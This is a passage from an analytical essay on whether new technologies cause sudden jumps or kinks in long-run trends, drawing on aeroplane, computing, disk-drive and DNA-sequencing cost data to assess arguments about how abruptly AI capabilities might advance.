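A new method can also improve for years in public without appearing on the graph, as aeroplanes did before they could cross the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour (26 knots), roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. But no aeroplane could fly the 1,600 miles across the ocean, so ships kept the transatlantic speed record until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing at an average of 106 knots.

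The earlier formula for a jump caused by secrecy also works here. Liners had been gaining about 0.22 knots a year, and aeroplanes about 5 knots a year since 1903. If aeroplanes were effectively hidden from the record for sixteen years, the expected jump is (5/0.22 − 1) × 16, or about 350 years. AI Impacts measured 351. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation compares an early aircraft's top speed with a ship's average over a whole voyage. Still, two fairly steady trends can produce an enormous jump if one of them has to pass a threshold before it counts.

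Missiles crossed a similar threshold in 1957. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it must be going very fast to travel far. Grace estimates that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, more than twenty times the previous record for delivering a military payload. She thinks someone watching rockets improve could plausibly have predicted the jump.

A warning time of zero is misleading for these cases. A forecaster who followed aeroplane range and speed had sixteen years of useful data before 1919. AI benchmarks that give credit only for finished tasks could hide a new method's progress in the same way.

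### Famous inventions without a jump

AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in American syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015, even though penicillin transformed the treatment of bacterial infections and syphilis was one of its main early uses. Deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could plausibly have been using penicillin widely.

One reason is that the previous drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", already worked. Grace found that penicillin was apparently not much more effective than the older drug when patients took it. But the older drug was much more unpleasant, so penicillin probably helped more people complete their treatment. The researchers therefore also considered the total burden of treatment, including its unpleasantness. They had no good numbers for this, but progress had already been extremely fast. Not long before, doctors had been using mercury and deliberately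 infecting patients with malaria.

Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin appears to have produced a jump of 10 to 25 years in cotton cleaned per worker per day, but the data are too poor to count it as robust. American cotton production grew just as fast before the gin as after it. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, fell short of a ten-year jump.

Korzekwa often found that a supposed jump was smaller than expected, or absent, because earlier progress had already been rapid. The Haber process for making fertiliser, for instance, followed two other new processes within about a decade, one of them more than twice as good as its predecessor. Korzekwa's explanation is that most of his examples date from centuries when technology in general was speeding up. An invention's fame is therefore weak evidence that it caused a jump.

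### How good the first versions were

Korzekwa's post also gives evidence about whether new methods start behind old ones. He finds that the first version of a major new technology is almost always of little practical use. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. Alcock and Brown's flight ended in a crash landing. The first equipment for purifying penicillin produced too little to keep the first patient alive, and the first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication.

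This is compatible with jumps of hundreds of years, because designers often reach a milestone by sacrificing everything else. A team converting a wartime bomber to cross the ocean could give up bomb capacity for range. The converted aircraft produced a large jump in crossing speed but was not yet much use for regular travel. Christiano's first premise therefore holds up better for overall usefulness than for any single feature.

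Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception in Korzekwa. The United States needed a usable weapon quickly, in secret and with very scarce materials, so its engineers solved many practical problems before the first test. Korzekwa thinks they would otherwise have built at least one useless device first. A critic replied that a bomb needs a critical mass of uranium or plutonium and that obtaining enough was the hard part, so building a feeble prototype first would have made no sense.

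Korzekwa expects new AI methods to appear first in rather poor systems, but this exception leads him to think that a multi-billion-dollar state project could produce a first version that is already dangerous. A large budget doesn't guarantee that outcome, since a developer with plenty of money can still test many weak prototypes if each one is cheap.

He is cautious about the patterns, estimating a roughly 50% chance that at least one of them is mostly wrong. He took most of his examples from technologies that people had suggested as possible jumps.

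### Changes in the rate of progress

The project set out to find jumps, but it also found kinks. Grace counted 15 of the 38 trends as having a relatively sharp change in their rate of progress. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a jump.

| Trend | When the rate changed | Old rate | New rate | Ratio | Jump at that point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superconducting temperature | 1987 | 0.41 K a year | 5.7 K a year | 14 | 140 years |
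| Aircraft speed | 1956 | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year | 8 | 19 years |
| Land speed | Soon after the first jet-propelled record | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year | 91 | None against the whole record |
| Book production | After the printing press | Doubling in 104 years | Doubling in 43 years | 2.4 | About 180 years, not robust |
| Telecommunications (bandwidth × distance) | Introduction of fibre optics | Doubling in 6 years | Doubling in 2 years | 3 | None |

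Land speed has the biggest change in the table but no jump of ten years when measured against the whole record, because the new records came so close together that none was very far from the average trend. Treating the record as several separate trends, and expecting each recent burst to continue, gives four jumps of 12 to 25 years. Grace thinks the sharp changes in rate are the more basic fact in either case.

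Telecommunications also shows that a new method can triple the rate of progress without causing a jump. But Korzekwa notes that a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially, also fits the entire record of more than 150 years. The change may therefore not be a true kink, and fibre optics might have arrived during a smooth acceleration.

Grace suggests that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely. The numbers seem to support this. Fourteen of the 20 trends with jumps had a rate change at the same time as a jump, while at most one of the 18 trends without jumps had any sharp rate change.

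However, the method could have produced some of this association. Sparse records can make a kink look like small jumps, as in the earlier example. The researchers also generally waited for two surprises before accepting a new rate, so they were likely to count jumps near the rate changes they recognised. Grace describes the count as a quick observation that needs checking.

Some jumps led to no further progress for a long time. After the Egyptian pyramids, nobody built a taller structure for nearly four thousand years. It apparently took forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*, which lost money for years and never filled its cargo holds. Both were very large objects that someone wanted and could pay for. The jumps in superconductors and fibre optics introduced new methods that could be improved further, which seems a better reason to expect a steeper slope afterwards.

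### Sensitivity to the metric and the early data

The size of a jump can depend heavily on the metric. AI Impacts calculates that the Eiffel Tower represented about 10,000 years of progress at the previous rate in the height of the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years in the height of the tallest free-standing structure existing at the time. The previous rate for the first metric is an average over thousands of years of slow progress. The second metric had been rising much faster, because earlier tall buildings had disappeared and new ones had recently been catching up to their height.

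Some kinds of metric also jump more often than others. The project distinguishes product features, which are desirable but not the main point of a technology, from product performance, which is how well the technology serves its purpose. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, contained 73 of the 88 jumps. The six trends in product performance contained two, neither large. This fits the idea that people make steadier progress on things they care about, though six trends is a small group. Grace leaves open whether trends jump less when more effort goes directly into them, an idea close to Christiano's claim about large fields.

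The shape of the old trend can affect the size of a jump just as much. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the size of British warships had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. The 1858 telegraph's jump falls from 2,085 years to about 200 if steamship speeds were growing exponentially instead of linearly. The 1866 cable's jump falls from 1,335 years to about 12 with an exponential trend, which is already extremely steep because it includes the first cable.

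In the oldest records, the size of a jump can also depend on one doubtful measurement. The trend before the Pyramid of Djoser, built around 2650 BC, rests on two points: a structure 5 metres high in about 10,000 BC and one 13 metres high in about 4000 BC. If height grew at a constant percentage rate, the 62.5-metre pyramid was about 8,500 years ahead of the trend. Grace is unsure about the 13-metre figure because that structure supported a temple that looks about equally tall. Counting the temple would double the height to 26 metres and reduce the jump to about 1,800 years, which is still large.

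The same problem affects the change in the rate of progress in light intensity. Grace puts progress before the 1940s at about half a percent a year. Korzekwa, who starts in 1800, finds a doubling about every ten years, or 7% a year. Both agree that progress later became far faster, but their estimates imply very different answers about how sharply the rate changed.

A critic of Korzekwa's post argued that anyone free to choose the technology, metric and period can find whatever pattern they want. The robustness judgements only partly address this objection, because they assess whether a jump is clear on a given metric, not whether the metric was worth following. The objection is much stronger for the 1866 cable than for nuclear weapons, whose jump in energy per weight appears under every reasonable choice of trend.

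The survey is mainly evidence that kinks, or sharp changes in slope, are fairly common in trends that people suspect of jumping. It can't give a rate for technology in general, and its figures may be too high or too low because of how the researchers chose cases. They picked many because a jump seemed likely, which would inflate the number of kinks if jumps and kinks usually occur together. But they had no particular reason to look for trends that bent without jumping, as telecommunications apparently did, so they may have missed some. Grace also leaves open whether the growth rates changed abruptly or gradually.

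## Computing hardware and disk drives

Engineers have replaced the basic technology of computing several times, while its purpose, doing arithmetic quickly and cheaply, has stayed roughly the same. If new technologies usually bend a trend, the trend in computing should have several kinks. It has a very large one around 1945, when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones, and a smaller one around 1985, when no such replacement was under way.

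### The cost of a calculation since 1850

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2007) compared 253 ways of computing, from a clerk with a pencil to the personal computers of 2006. His unit of computing power is roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds. For each device, he estimated the inflation-adjusted cost of a unit of computing power, including the machine's price and running costs.

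Mechanical calculators were a big business before the first electronic computer. Manufacturers built about 780,000 calculating devices between 1911 and 1920. But the machines were not much better than people. In 1909, Burroughs reported that a clerk using its calculator added columns of figures six times as fast as by hand. As late as 1946, an abacus champion in Tokyo beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan, winning four of their five contests.

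Nordhaus fitted joined straight lines to the logarithm of cost. The rates below are logarithmic, so a rate of 45% means the cost falls each year to 64% of the previous year's level.

| Period | Main technologies | Fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1945 | Pencil and paper, mechanical and electromechanical calculators, relays | 0.6% | 115 years |
| 1945–1955 | Vacuum tubes | 45% | 18 months |
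| 1955–1965 | Vacuum tubes, then transistors | 43% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | Transistors, first microprocessors | 36% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | Microprocessors replacing older transistor machines | 22% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | Microprocessors | 74% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | Microprocessors | 61% | 14 months |

The best single date for the first break is 1944, though neighbouring years fit nearly as well. In the table, the slope is 75 times steeper after the break, but the old rate is too uncertain for that ratio to be reliable. Elsewhere Nordhaus estimates the early gains at around 3% a year, which would make the new slope 15 times the old one. Even that is nearly twice the eightfold rise in the earlier scenario of a sudden new AI paradigm.

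The early data are crude. Nordhaus found 32 technologies from before 1940 but considers the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12, and some estimates of an early machine's performance differ by a factor of three. However, an error of that size spread over ninety years changes the yearly rate by only about one percentage point.

A change in how he measured performance can't account for much of the kink. He measured machines by their addition speed until about 1944 and by broader formulas and benchmarks afterwards, but addition speed alone grew at nearly the same rate as his index from 1900 to 1978. He also had a colleague run additions and multiplications on a modern personal computer. By that test, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion in his index.

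There may also have been a jump when electronic machines arrived. A fit with joined lines can't show one, because it turns any sudden gain into a steeper slope. The typical machine of the 1940s was 94 times as fast as the typical machine of 1900–1939, but a calculation on it cost between a third and a quarter as much. These typical machines are about 24 years apart. If the old rate of improvement was 3% a year, the jump was equal to very roughly 130 extra years of progress in speed and 18 in cost, after subtracting those 24 years.

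### Why the transistor hardly changed the slope

Transistors entered Nordhaus's data in 1956 and had replaced vacuum tubes in it by the early 1960s, but the rate of progress barely changed. It also didn't rise when manufacturers began making integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. The microprocessor, an integrated circuit that holds a computer's whole central processor, arrived in 1971, during a slowdown.

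One reason the transistor bent the trend less than vacuum tubes did is that it replaced a technology that was improving much faster. Mechanical calculators had been improving by at most 3% a year, so almost any steadily improving successor would have bent the trend. Vacuum-tube computers were improving by 45% a year. To steepen the slope another fifteenfold, transistor computers would have had to become more than 800 times cheaper every year.

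Some replacements also changed more than others. According to Nordhaus, engineers developed the main elements of the modern computer at nearly the same time, around the start of the Second World War, including stored programs, relays, vacuum tubes and better software. Later engineers mostly put better components into a design that John von Neumann had described in the mid-1940s. The large kink came with the first of these new machines, and later versions kept up the pace of improvement. AI capability is already rising quickly, so most new AI methods are more like the transistor, one of the later components, than the first electronic computer.

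The break in 1985 is harder to explain because the microprocessor was already 14 years old when the rate more than tripled, from 22% to 74%. Part of this increase only made up for the earlier slowdown, whose cause Nordhaus could not establish. Costs fell by an average of 37% a year between 1945 and 1980 and by 64% a year afterwards, so the new rate was about 1.7 times the earlier long-run rate.

The microprocessor may have had a delayed effect on Nordhaus's trend lines. He fits them to all the machines in his sample, including those far from the best of their time, so a change in the mix of machines can bend them. The typical machine of the 1980s had half the memory of its 1970s counterpart, which suggests that small computers had become a larger part of the sample. If so, forecasters had more than a decade to notice the microprocessor before the trend changed. However, Nordhaus doesn't test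 the microprocessor explanation, and his choice of benchmarks also changed in about 1984.

| Measurement | Electronic computers after calculators | Transistors after vacuum tubes | Microprocessors after older transistor machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First result in the data | 1942 | 1956 | 1971 |
| Gap to the state of the art | Far ahead in speed, modestly ahead in cost (typical machines) | Not reported | Not reported |
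| Date of crossover | About 1944 | 1956–1961, while both were in use | 1971–1979, while both were in use |
| Jump in years at the old rate | Very roughly 18 in cost, 130 in speed | None visible | None visible |
| Slopes before and after | 0.6–3%, then 45% a year | 45%, then 43% a year | 36%, then 22%, then 74% from 1985 |

### A nearly straight line made of S-curves

Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that the number of transistors in a given area of chip was doubling every year. Many people now use the name for progress in computing generally, including progress in the decades before the transistor. The blog post *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009) explains this longer trend as a series of S-curves, one for each technology, as Jim Keller does. According to the post, neither the Great Depression nor the world wars made a meaningful difference to the trend.

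If each technology in the chain improves performance by a factor F before its successor takes over, and takeovers happen every T years, the long-run logarithmic growth rate is ln F / T. A hundredfold improvement every ten years gives 46% a year, about the rate Nordhaus finds just after World War II.

Suppose each technology improves about threefold in its first three years in the lead, tenfold in the next four and about threefold in the last three. Its growth rate starts at 38% a year, rises to 58% and falls back to 38%. Five such technologies in a row improve performance ten-billion-fold in fifty years. On a logarithmic chart of all fifty years, the frontier curve stays within about 1% of the chart's height of a straight line. But someone who planned from the first three years' data would find progress about 50% faster over the next four.

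A straight line over half a century is therefore compatible with frequent small kinks. But the S-curves don't explain why the long-run line is straight. It stays straight only if F and T remain roughly constant, or at least change together. If successors start arriving every five years and each still brings a hundredfold improvement, the long-run slope doubles.

Nordhaus's results fit the S-curve account only after 1945. Before then, decades of improvement had made mechanical calculators perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. The post's claim about the world wars is also hard to reconcile with a break in 1944, unless progress had been speeding up smoothly for decades and Nordhaus's joined lines made the acceleration look sudden.

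### Growth faster than exponential

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested that possibility in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, using six measures: storage per unit of volume, bandwidth, calculations per second, and each of these per dollar. Five of the six records begin in the nineteenth century. Unlike Nordhaus, the researchers kept only results that beat every earlier one, so their curves show the frontier.

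They compared four shapes on a logarithmic scale:

- a straight line, meaning a constant doubling time;
- two joined straight lines, meaning a kink;
- a hyperbolic curve, whose doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year;
- a double exponential.

They rejected the single straight line for all six measures. A chain of S-curves with constant F and T therefore doesn't fit the full period, but a chain in which successors arrive sooner or improve more still could.

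The researchers could not tell whether the data showed a kink or a smooth acceleration. They compared the two using a score that rewards a close fit but penalises extra parameters. Two joined lines scored better than the hyperbolic curve on five of the six measures, but the differences were too small to decide between them. The curves nearly coincide over the period with data and separate widely only when extended into the future.

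Nagy and colleagues also disagree with Nordhaus about what a breakpoint means. The investor Steve Jurvetson had warned them that anyone who picks the segments of a trend by eye can tell whatever story they like, so they let the fitting procedure choose the dates. They still declined to interpret the breaks as technological revolutions. They expect fits made of joined lines to forecast badly, because an analyst who accepts one unexplained change of slope has no reason to rule out another.

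The hyperbolic curve predicts infinite performance at a finite date, which is impossible. Suppose a doubling time is 8 years in 1900 and shrinks by 0.05 years annually. It reaches 3 years in 2000 and zero in 2060, so a forecaster who believes in this smooth curve must also expect the trend to break before 2060. For the real series, estimates of when the doubling time would reach zero are too uncertain to be useful.

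In the case of computing, other evidence favours a kink in the 1940s.

Engineers introduced a new kind of machine at about that time. Nordhaus's rates also fell for three decades after the war before rising in 1985, whereas a smooth acceleration would require them to rise steadily.

### Smaller disk drives

Computing gives little evidence on whether new technologies start out worse than old ones, because Nordhaus doesn't compare each technology's first machines with their best rivals. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, made disk drives the best-known example of new technologies that start out worse.

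In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Christensen described how manufacturers moved from 14-inch drives to 8-inch, 5.25-inch and 3.5-inch ones. Each smaller drive initially stored less than the established one, so it was of little use to the established drive's main customers. But it suited the makers of smaller computers, who cared about bulk as well as capacity. Their purchases supported further development until the smaller drive was good enough for the original customers too.

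This supports Christiano's first premise, that new methods start out behind the old ones. It also suggests that niche customers pay for the new method in the meantime because they value something else about it.

Customers can switch to a new technology well before it outperforms the old one. In Christensen's theory, the established technology eventually offers more performance than most customers need, and they switch once the new one meets their needs. Suppose customers need 100 megabytes. The large drive stores 100 megabytes and its capacity doubles every three years, while the small drive stores 25 megabytes and its capacity doubles every two. Customers can switch after four years, when the small drive reaches 100 megabytes and the large one about 250. At these rates, the small drive would not catch up with the large one until year 12.

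The large drive's makers might stop improving it when their customers leave. The frontier curve for capacity would then stay flat for almost three years. Once the small drive passed 250 megabytes, the curve would rise again at one and a half times the old rate. The takeover would appear in year 4 on a graph of sales, but not until some time in year 7 on a graph of capacity.

Critics have questioned how far the disk-drive story generalises, and *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) summarises several of their objections. Cohan suggested that Christensen's results might not hold as well in a random sample, and Danneels called for a test on a comprehensive list of technologies. Others complained that analysts can identify a "disruptive" technology only in hindsight. A sample of successful newcomers leaves out those that began worse than the established technology and never caught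 up.

Much of the wider dispute is about companies. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* cites, for example, King and Tucci's 2002 study of established firms entering new market niches. The shape of a frontier curve depends on whether a new technology initially performs worse than the old one, not on whether the old firms survive.

### How often newcomers start below

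Sood and Tellis avoided selecting only successes by including every technology that companies had ever sold in seven markets: lighting, data transfer, computer memory, printers, display monitors, music recording and painkillers. This gave them 36 technologies, which they followed for about 50 years on average. *Marketing Science* published the study in 2011.

They compared each newcomer with the best existing technology on the feature that mattered most to mainstream customers, such as resolution for monitors. Their main results were:

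- 47% of the technologies entered below the dominant one, so about half entered at or above it.
- 16% entered below and later overtook it. That is six technologies, or about a third of those that started below.
- In four cases, two in computer memory and two in lighting, a technology that had lost the lead regained it.
- Most technologies did not follow S-curves. They stood still for long periods and then improved in spurts.

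Altogether, 55% of the technologies (about twenty) overtook the dominant one at some point, and only six of those had started below it. Someone looking only at sales would have had no warning of most of the successful newcomers.

But Sood and Tellis date a technology's entry from its first commercial product, and they note that the underlying science often appeared in laboratories years or decades earlier. A technology that was ahead when it reached the market may therefore have spent a long time behind in the laboratory. Their results count against the claim that new products start behind, but don't show how new methods perform when researchers first test them.

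A forecaster who tracks performance alone may see a new technology take the lead while it is still behind on value for money. When Sood and Tellis measured printers by resolution per dollar, four of five technologies entered below the dominant one. Among the technologies that entered below on performance, 88% also cost more.

The study doesn't test Christensen's disk-drive evidence directly. Sood and Tellis define a technology by its scientific principle, so they count all magnetic storage as one technology and a change in drive size as an improvement within it.

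### Forecasting the crossover

Uneven progress makes it hard to predict a crossover by extrapolation. In lighting, gas-discharge lamps stagnated for years and lost the lead to arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost twenty years, a large improvement put gas-discharge lamps back in the lead. Anyone who had extended a straight line through the years of stagnation would have predicted that gas-discharge lamps would never catch up.

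An earlier article by the same researchers, *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), found long plateaus and sudden steps in a sample of 14 technologies from four markets. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues used this pattern to build a forecasting model, Step And Wait, which they proposed as an alternative to rules such as Moore's law.

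Sood and Tellis also tested how well a statistical model could predict when one technology would overtake another. They left out each technology in turn, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the missing crossover. The model's inputs included the new technology's price, its order of entry and its latest yearly improvement. Even with yearly updates, the average error for performance crossovers was 6.1 years, partly because of two false alarms. That is about twice the three years' notice in the optimistic version of Christiano's argument. An expert following both technologies closely might do better, since the model used so little information.

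Broad cost trends are more predictable. Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors* reports on later work by some of the researchers from the superexponential study. They compared Moore's law, generalized to mean steady exponential improvement over time, with Wright's law, which ties the fall in cost to cumulative production. Wright's law was the most accurate of the rules they tried, and Moore's law was close behind over periods of up to a few decades.

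The two laws agree when production grows exponentially. Under Wright's law, cost is proportional to x^(−w), where x is cumulative production and w is a constant. If x grows as e^(gt), cost falls as e^(−wgt), at a steady logarithmic rate of w × g a year. If g doubles, cost starts falling twice as fast.

Wright's law may also explain why a new technology's line is often steeper. Manufacturers had built about 910,000 calculating devices by 1920, so doubling their experience meant building another 910,000. The makers of a new machine with ten units in existence needed to build only ten more. If both technologies gained equally from each doubling, the new one could improve much faster at first, but its advantage would shrink as its production grew. Anyone who extended its early slope would overestimate its later progress.

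## The cost of DNA sequencing

Since 2001, the US government's National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost of reading DNA at the sequencing centres it funds. Its estimate of the cost of sequencing one human genome fell steadily until October 2007, then far faster from January 2008, when it began basing the estimate on a different kind of machine. This record is much better than the one for early computing because the centres reported their spending and output every three or six months.

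Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, give the figures from which the rates below follow.

| Period | Cost per genome at start and end | The cost fell each year by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2001 – October 2004 | $95.3 million to $18.5 million | 1.7 |
| October 2004 – October 2007 | $18.5 million to $7.1 million | 1.4 |
| January 2008 – January 2012 | $3.1 million to $7,666 | 4.5 |
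| January 2012 – April 2015 | $7,666 to $4,211 | 1.2 |
| July 2015 – May 2022 | $1,363 to $525 | 1.15 |

### The size of the kink

Over the first six years, the cost fell by a factor of 1.53 a year. This was slightly faster than Moore's law, which NHGRI draws on the same graph as a doubling of computing power every two years, or a factor of 1.41 a year. On a logarithmic axis, the slope from 2008 to 2012 was 3.5 times as steep as before. Extending the old trend from October 2007 would have predicted a cost of about $1.2 million for January 2012, roughly 150 times the actual cost.

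Between October 2007 and January 2008, the cost fell from $7.1 million to $3.1 million, which would have taken two years at the old rate. After subtracting the three months that passed, the jump was 1.7 years, far below the ten that AI Impacts requires. But the cost kept falling fast, and it was six years ahead of the old trend by October 2008 and nearly twelve by January 2012.

DNA sequencing complicates the earlier explanation of why the transistor hardly changed the slope in computing. The old sequencing method was improving by 43% a year in logarithmic terms, almost as fast as vacuum-tube computers, yet its successor still steepened the trend. Part of that change only restored the old method's earlier pace, because the old method had been slowing. But the new slope was still nearly three times as steep as the slope in the first three years of the series.

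### From capillaries to slides

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units called bases, and a human genome has about three billion of them. Laboratories break the DNA into fragments, read each fragment several times, and work out how the fragments fit together.

Until 2007, the centres used Sanger sequencing. They inserted each fragment into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. An enzyme then made more copies in a mixture that included some altered bases, each with a coloured dye. Copying stopped wherever the enzyme added an altered base, so the copies varied in length. An electric field pulled them through a thin tube called a capillary, and the shortest moved fastest. A detector read the colours as the copies passed, and the order of the colours gave the sequence.

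Sanger reads were accurate and, at 500 to 600 bases, fairly long. But every fragment needed its own bacterial clone, reaction and pass through a capillary. Generating the raw data for the first human genome took several hundred capillary machines, several years and about $300 million, according to *Accurate Whole Human Genome Sequencing using Reversible Terminator Chemistry* (Bentley, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2008).

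The company 454 Life Sciences found a way to read hundreds of thousands of DNA fragments at once. *Genome Sequencing in Open Microfabricated High Density Picoliter Reactors* (Margulies, Egholm and colleagues, 2005) describes the method. Each fragment sticks to its own bead, and a chemical reaction inside a droplet makes about ten million copies of it. The beads then settle into 1.6 million wells on a slide 6 centimetres square. The machine washes one type of base over the slide at a time. Wherever an enzyme adds that base to a growing copy, the well gives off light, and a camera records all the wells together. A four-hour run produced 25 million good bases.

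Solexa, which became part of Illumina, used a flat surface instead of the wells. Its machine copied each fragment in place on the surface to form a cluster about a thousandth of a millimetre wide. It then added all four bases at once, each with its own dye and a chemical block that stopped the enzyme after a single base. After photographing the colours, it removed the dyes and blocks and repeated the cycle.

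### Why parallel reading improves faster

If a run costs R and reads N fragments of L bases each, the cost per base is R/(N × L). With Sanger sequencing, reading more fragments meant paying for more clones, reactions and capillary passes, so R rose roughly in proportion to N. Laboratories could lower the cost of each step, but each fragment still needed its own reaction.

On a slide, N can rise while R stays almost the same. The wells on the 454 sequencer's slide were 0.05 millimetres apart. Halving that distance would fit four times as many wells on the slide, and they could all use the same camera and nearly the same wash of chemicals. If engineers could halve the distance every two years, the cost per base would halve every year, even without longer reads or cheaper chemicals. The switch to parallel reading therefore allowed faster improvement as well as a lower starting cost.

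Longer reads were a less efficient way to save money. Margulies and colleagues had already doubled their read length to 200 bases in preliminary experiments, but this took twice as many wash cycles.

### What a forecaster could have known in 2006

The 454 paper appeared in July 2005, two and a half years before the cost series bends, and reported several weaknesses in the machine. The reads averaged 110 bases, about a fifth of the length of Sanger reads. About 4% of the bases in a typical read were wrong, and long runs of the same base were especially hard to count. The machine had to cover a genome 10 to 12 times to match the accuracy that Sanger machines reached by covering it 7 or 8 times. The team had assembled only bacterial genomes and warned that mammalian genomes might need further methods.

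A reader who knew what a centre paid for a run could still have estimated how far the new machine was from competing with Sanger sequencing. Covering three billion bases 10 to 12 times at 25 million bases a run takes 1,200 to 1,440 runs. In July 2006, a Sanger genome cost about $11.5 million in the NHGRI series. The new machine would match that if a run cost about $8,000 to $9,600, including labour and a share of the machine's price.

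The rate of improvement was much harder to estimate from one machine's results. Margulies and colleagues did predict that shrinking the wells would increase output per unit of area, and compared this to the early development of computer chips. They forecast the mechanism behind the kink, but did not say when the improvement would come or how fast it would be.

Read length would also have been a poor guide to which machine would win. Early Solexa reads were only 35 bases long, a third as long as 454's. But by then laboratories had a reference human genome and could match short reads against it instead of assembling them from scratch. Between December 2007 and January 2008, Bentley and colleagues used six Solexa machines to sequence the genome of a Nigerian man for about $250,000 in chemicals and other supplies. They estimated that sequencing another person's genome with capillary machines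 had cost about $10 million in total. In NHGRI's series, 454 data appear for only one quarter before data from Illumina and a rival system called SOLiD replace them.

The clearest public statement that costs might fall faster came from NHGRI. Schloss recounts in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* that the institute began a ten-year grant programme in 2004 to cut sequencing costs a hundredfold in five years and a hundredfold again in the next five. Meeting both targets would mean cutting costs by a factor of about 2.5 a year, well above the 1.5 that Sanger sequencing was achieving.

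Counting from October 2004, the programme met its first goal early, by April 2009, and its second nine months late, in July 2015. Costs fell unevenly over that period. In October 2007, they were still six times higher than a constant 2.5-fold yearly decline would have made them, but a year later they were below that trend. The goals were a good guide to the average rate of decline over a decade, but not to when that rate would change.

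A funding goal is also weaker evidence of what people expected than a forecast is, since agencies may set goals they do not expect to meet. Schloss calls these goals ambitious, and the institute hedged by funding approaches ranging from miniature versions of Sanger sequencing to much riskier ideas.

The programme does support Christiano's claim that people invest in a new method before it overtakes the old ones. It paid for work on replacing Sanger sequencing years before the replacements entered NHGRI's cost series, and it contributed to versions of almost all the later commercial machines. It funded 67 lead researchers, 35 of whom had never had a grant from the US National Institutes of Health, NHGRI's parent body.

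### How the accounting sharpened the bend

NHGRI's staff had more warning than people who saw only the graph. Wetterstrand and LoTempio report in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that the centres began reporting the number and types of their machines in 2005, and that the institute often collected data on new machines before they entered production. But the cost series excluded the testing of new platforms and all data from the new methods before 2008, so it left out the period when they were still behind the old ones.

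The earlier formula for a jump caused by secrecy gives a rough date for the hidden crossover. In logarithmic terms, the old cost was falling by 43% a year and the new one by 150%. At those rates, a jump of 1.7 years corresponds to about eight months of hidden progress, which puts the crossover around May 2007. The cost fell even faster during 2008, and using that year's rate moves the crossover to about September 2007. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, who worked at NHGRI at the time, say the faster decline began in about 2006–2007.

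The small number of centres may also have made the bend sharper. NHGRI funded only three from 2008 to 2015, and they changed machines at about the same time. An average over thousands of laboratories would have changed slope more gradually, because some would have switched years later. Some laboratories still use capillary machines for small, high-quality jobs.

The figures from 2008 onward are also for a somewhat easier task, because NHGRI began to assume that a reference genome was available. NHGRI estimates the cost of a genome by multiplying the cost of raw DNA sequence by the size of a human genome and the number of times a laboratory must cover it. It assumed sixfold coverage for Sanger reads, tenfold for 454 and thirtyfold for Illumina and SOLiD.

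These assumptions affect the jump much more than the slope. Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of a million raw bases fell 26-fold, but the cost of a genome fell only fivefold because the new reads required five times the coverage. If Illumina reads had needed sixtyfold coverage, every estimate of a genome's cost from April 2008 onwards would double. The jump over those six months would shrink from 3.4 years to 1.8, but the later slope on a logarithmic axis would stay the same.

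The centres' output shows that the kink was not just an accounting change. They produced about 31 billion bases in the quarter to October 2005 and 30 billion in the quarter to October 2007, so Sanger output had stopped growing. In the quarter to October 2008 they produced 1,580 billion, 52 times as many as a year earlier, while the combined budget of the three largest centres rose only from $122 million to $123 million. Even after allowing for the extra coverage, that is a tenfold gain in one year.

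The five measurements look different depending on whether one starts from the instrument papers or the cost series.

| Measurement | From the instrument papers | From the cost series |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First published result | July 2005, a bacterial genome | January 2008, $3.1 million per human genome |
| Gap to the state of the art | Reads a fifth as long and less accurate | 2.3 times cheaper |
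| Date of crossover | About May to September 2007, estimated with the help of the cost series | January 2008 |
| Jump in years at the old rate | Not measurable | 1.7 |
| Slopes before and after | Too few results to estimate | Falls by a factor of 1.5 a year, then 4.5 until 2012 |

Someone reading the papers would have had about two years' warning of the kink, while someone watching only the cost series would have had none. Two years is less than the three years' notice in the optimistic version of Christiano's argument, but long enough to have been useful.

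### The slowdown after 2012

Extending the new slope from January 2012 would soon have been as wrong as extending the old one from 2008. It gives a cost of about $86 per genome in January 2015, when NHGRI's estimate was $3,970.

The largest later drop came in 2015, when the estimate fell from $4,211 to $1,363 in a single quarter. Wetterstrand and LoTempio attribute it to Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, which used largely the same chemistry but ran many instruments in parallel. At the slow rate of the previous three years, a drop this large would have taken almost six years. By that measure, the jump was more than three times the size of the one in 2008. Costs fell no faster afterward, by only about 13% a year, compared with 35% a year under Sanger sequencing.

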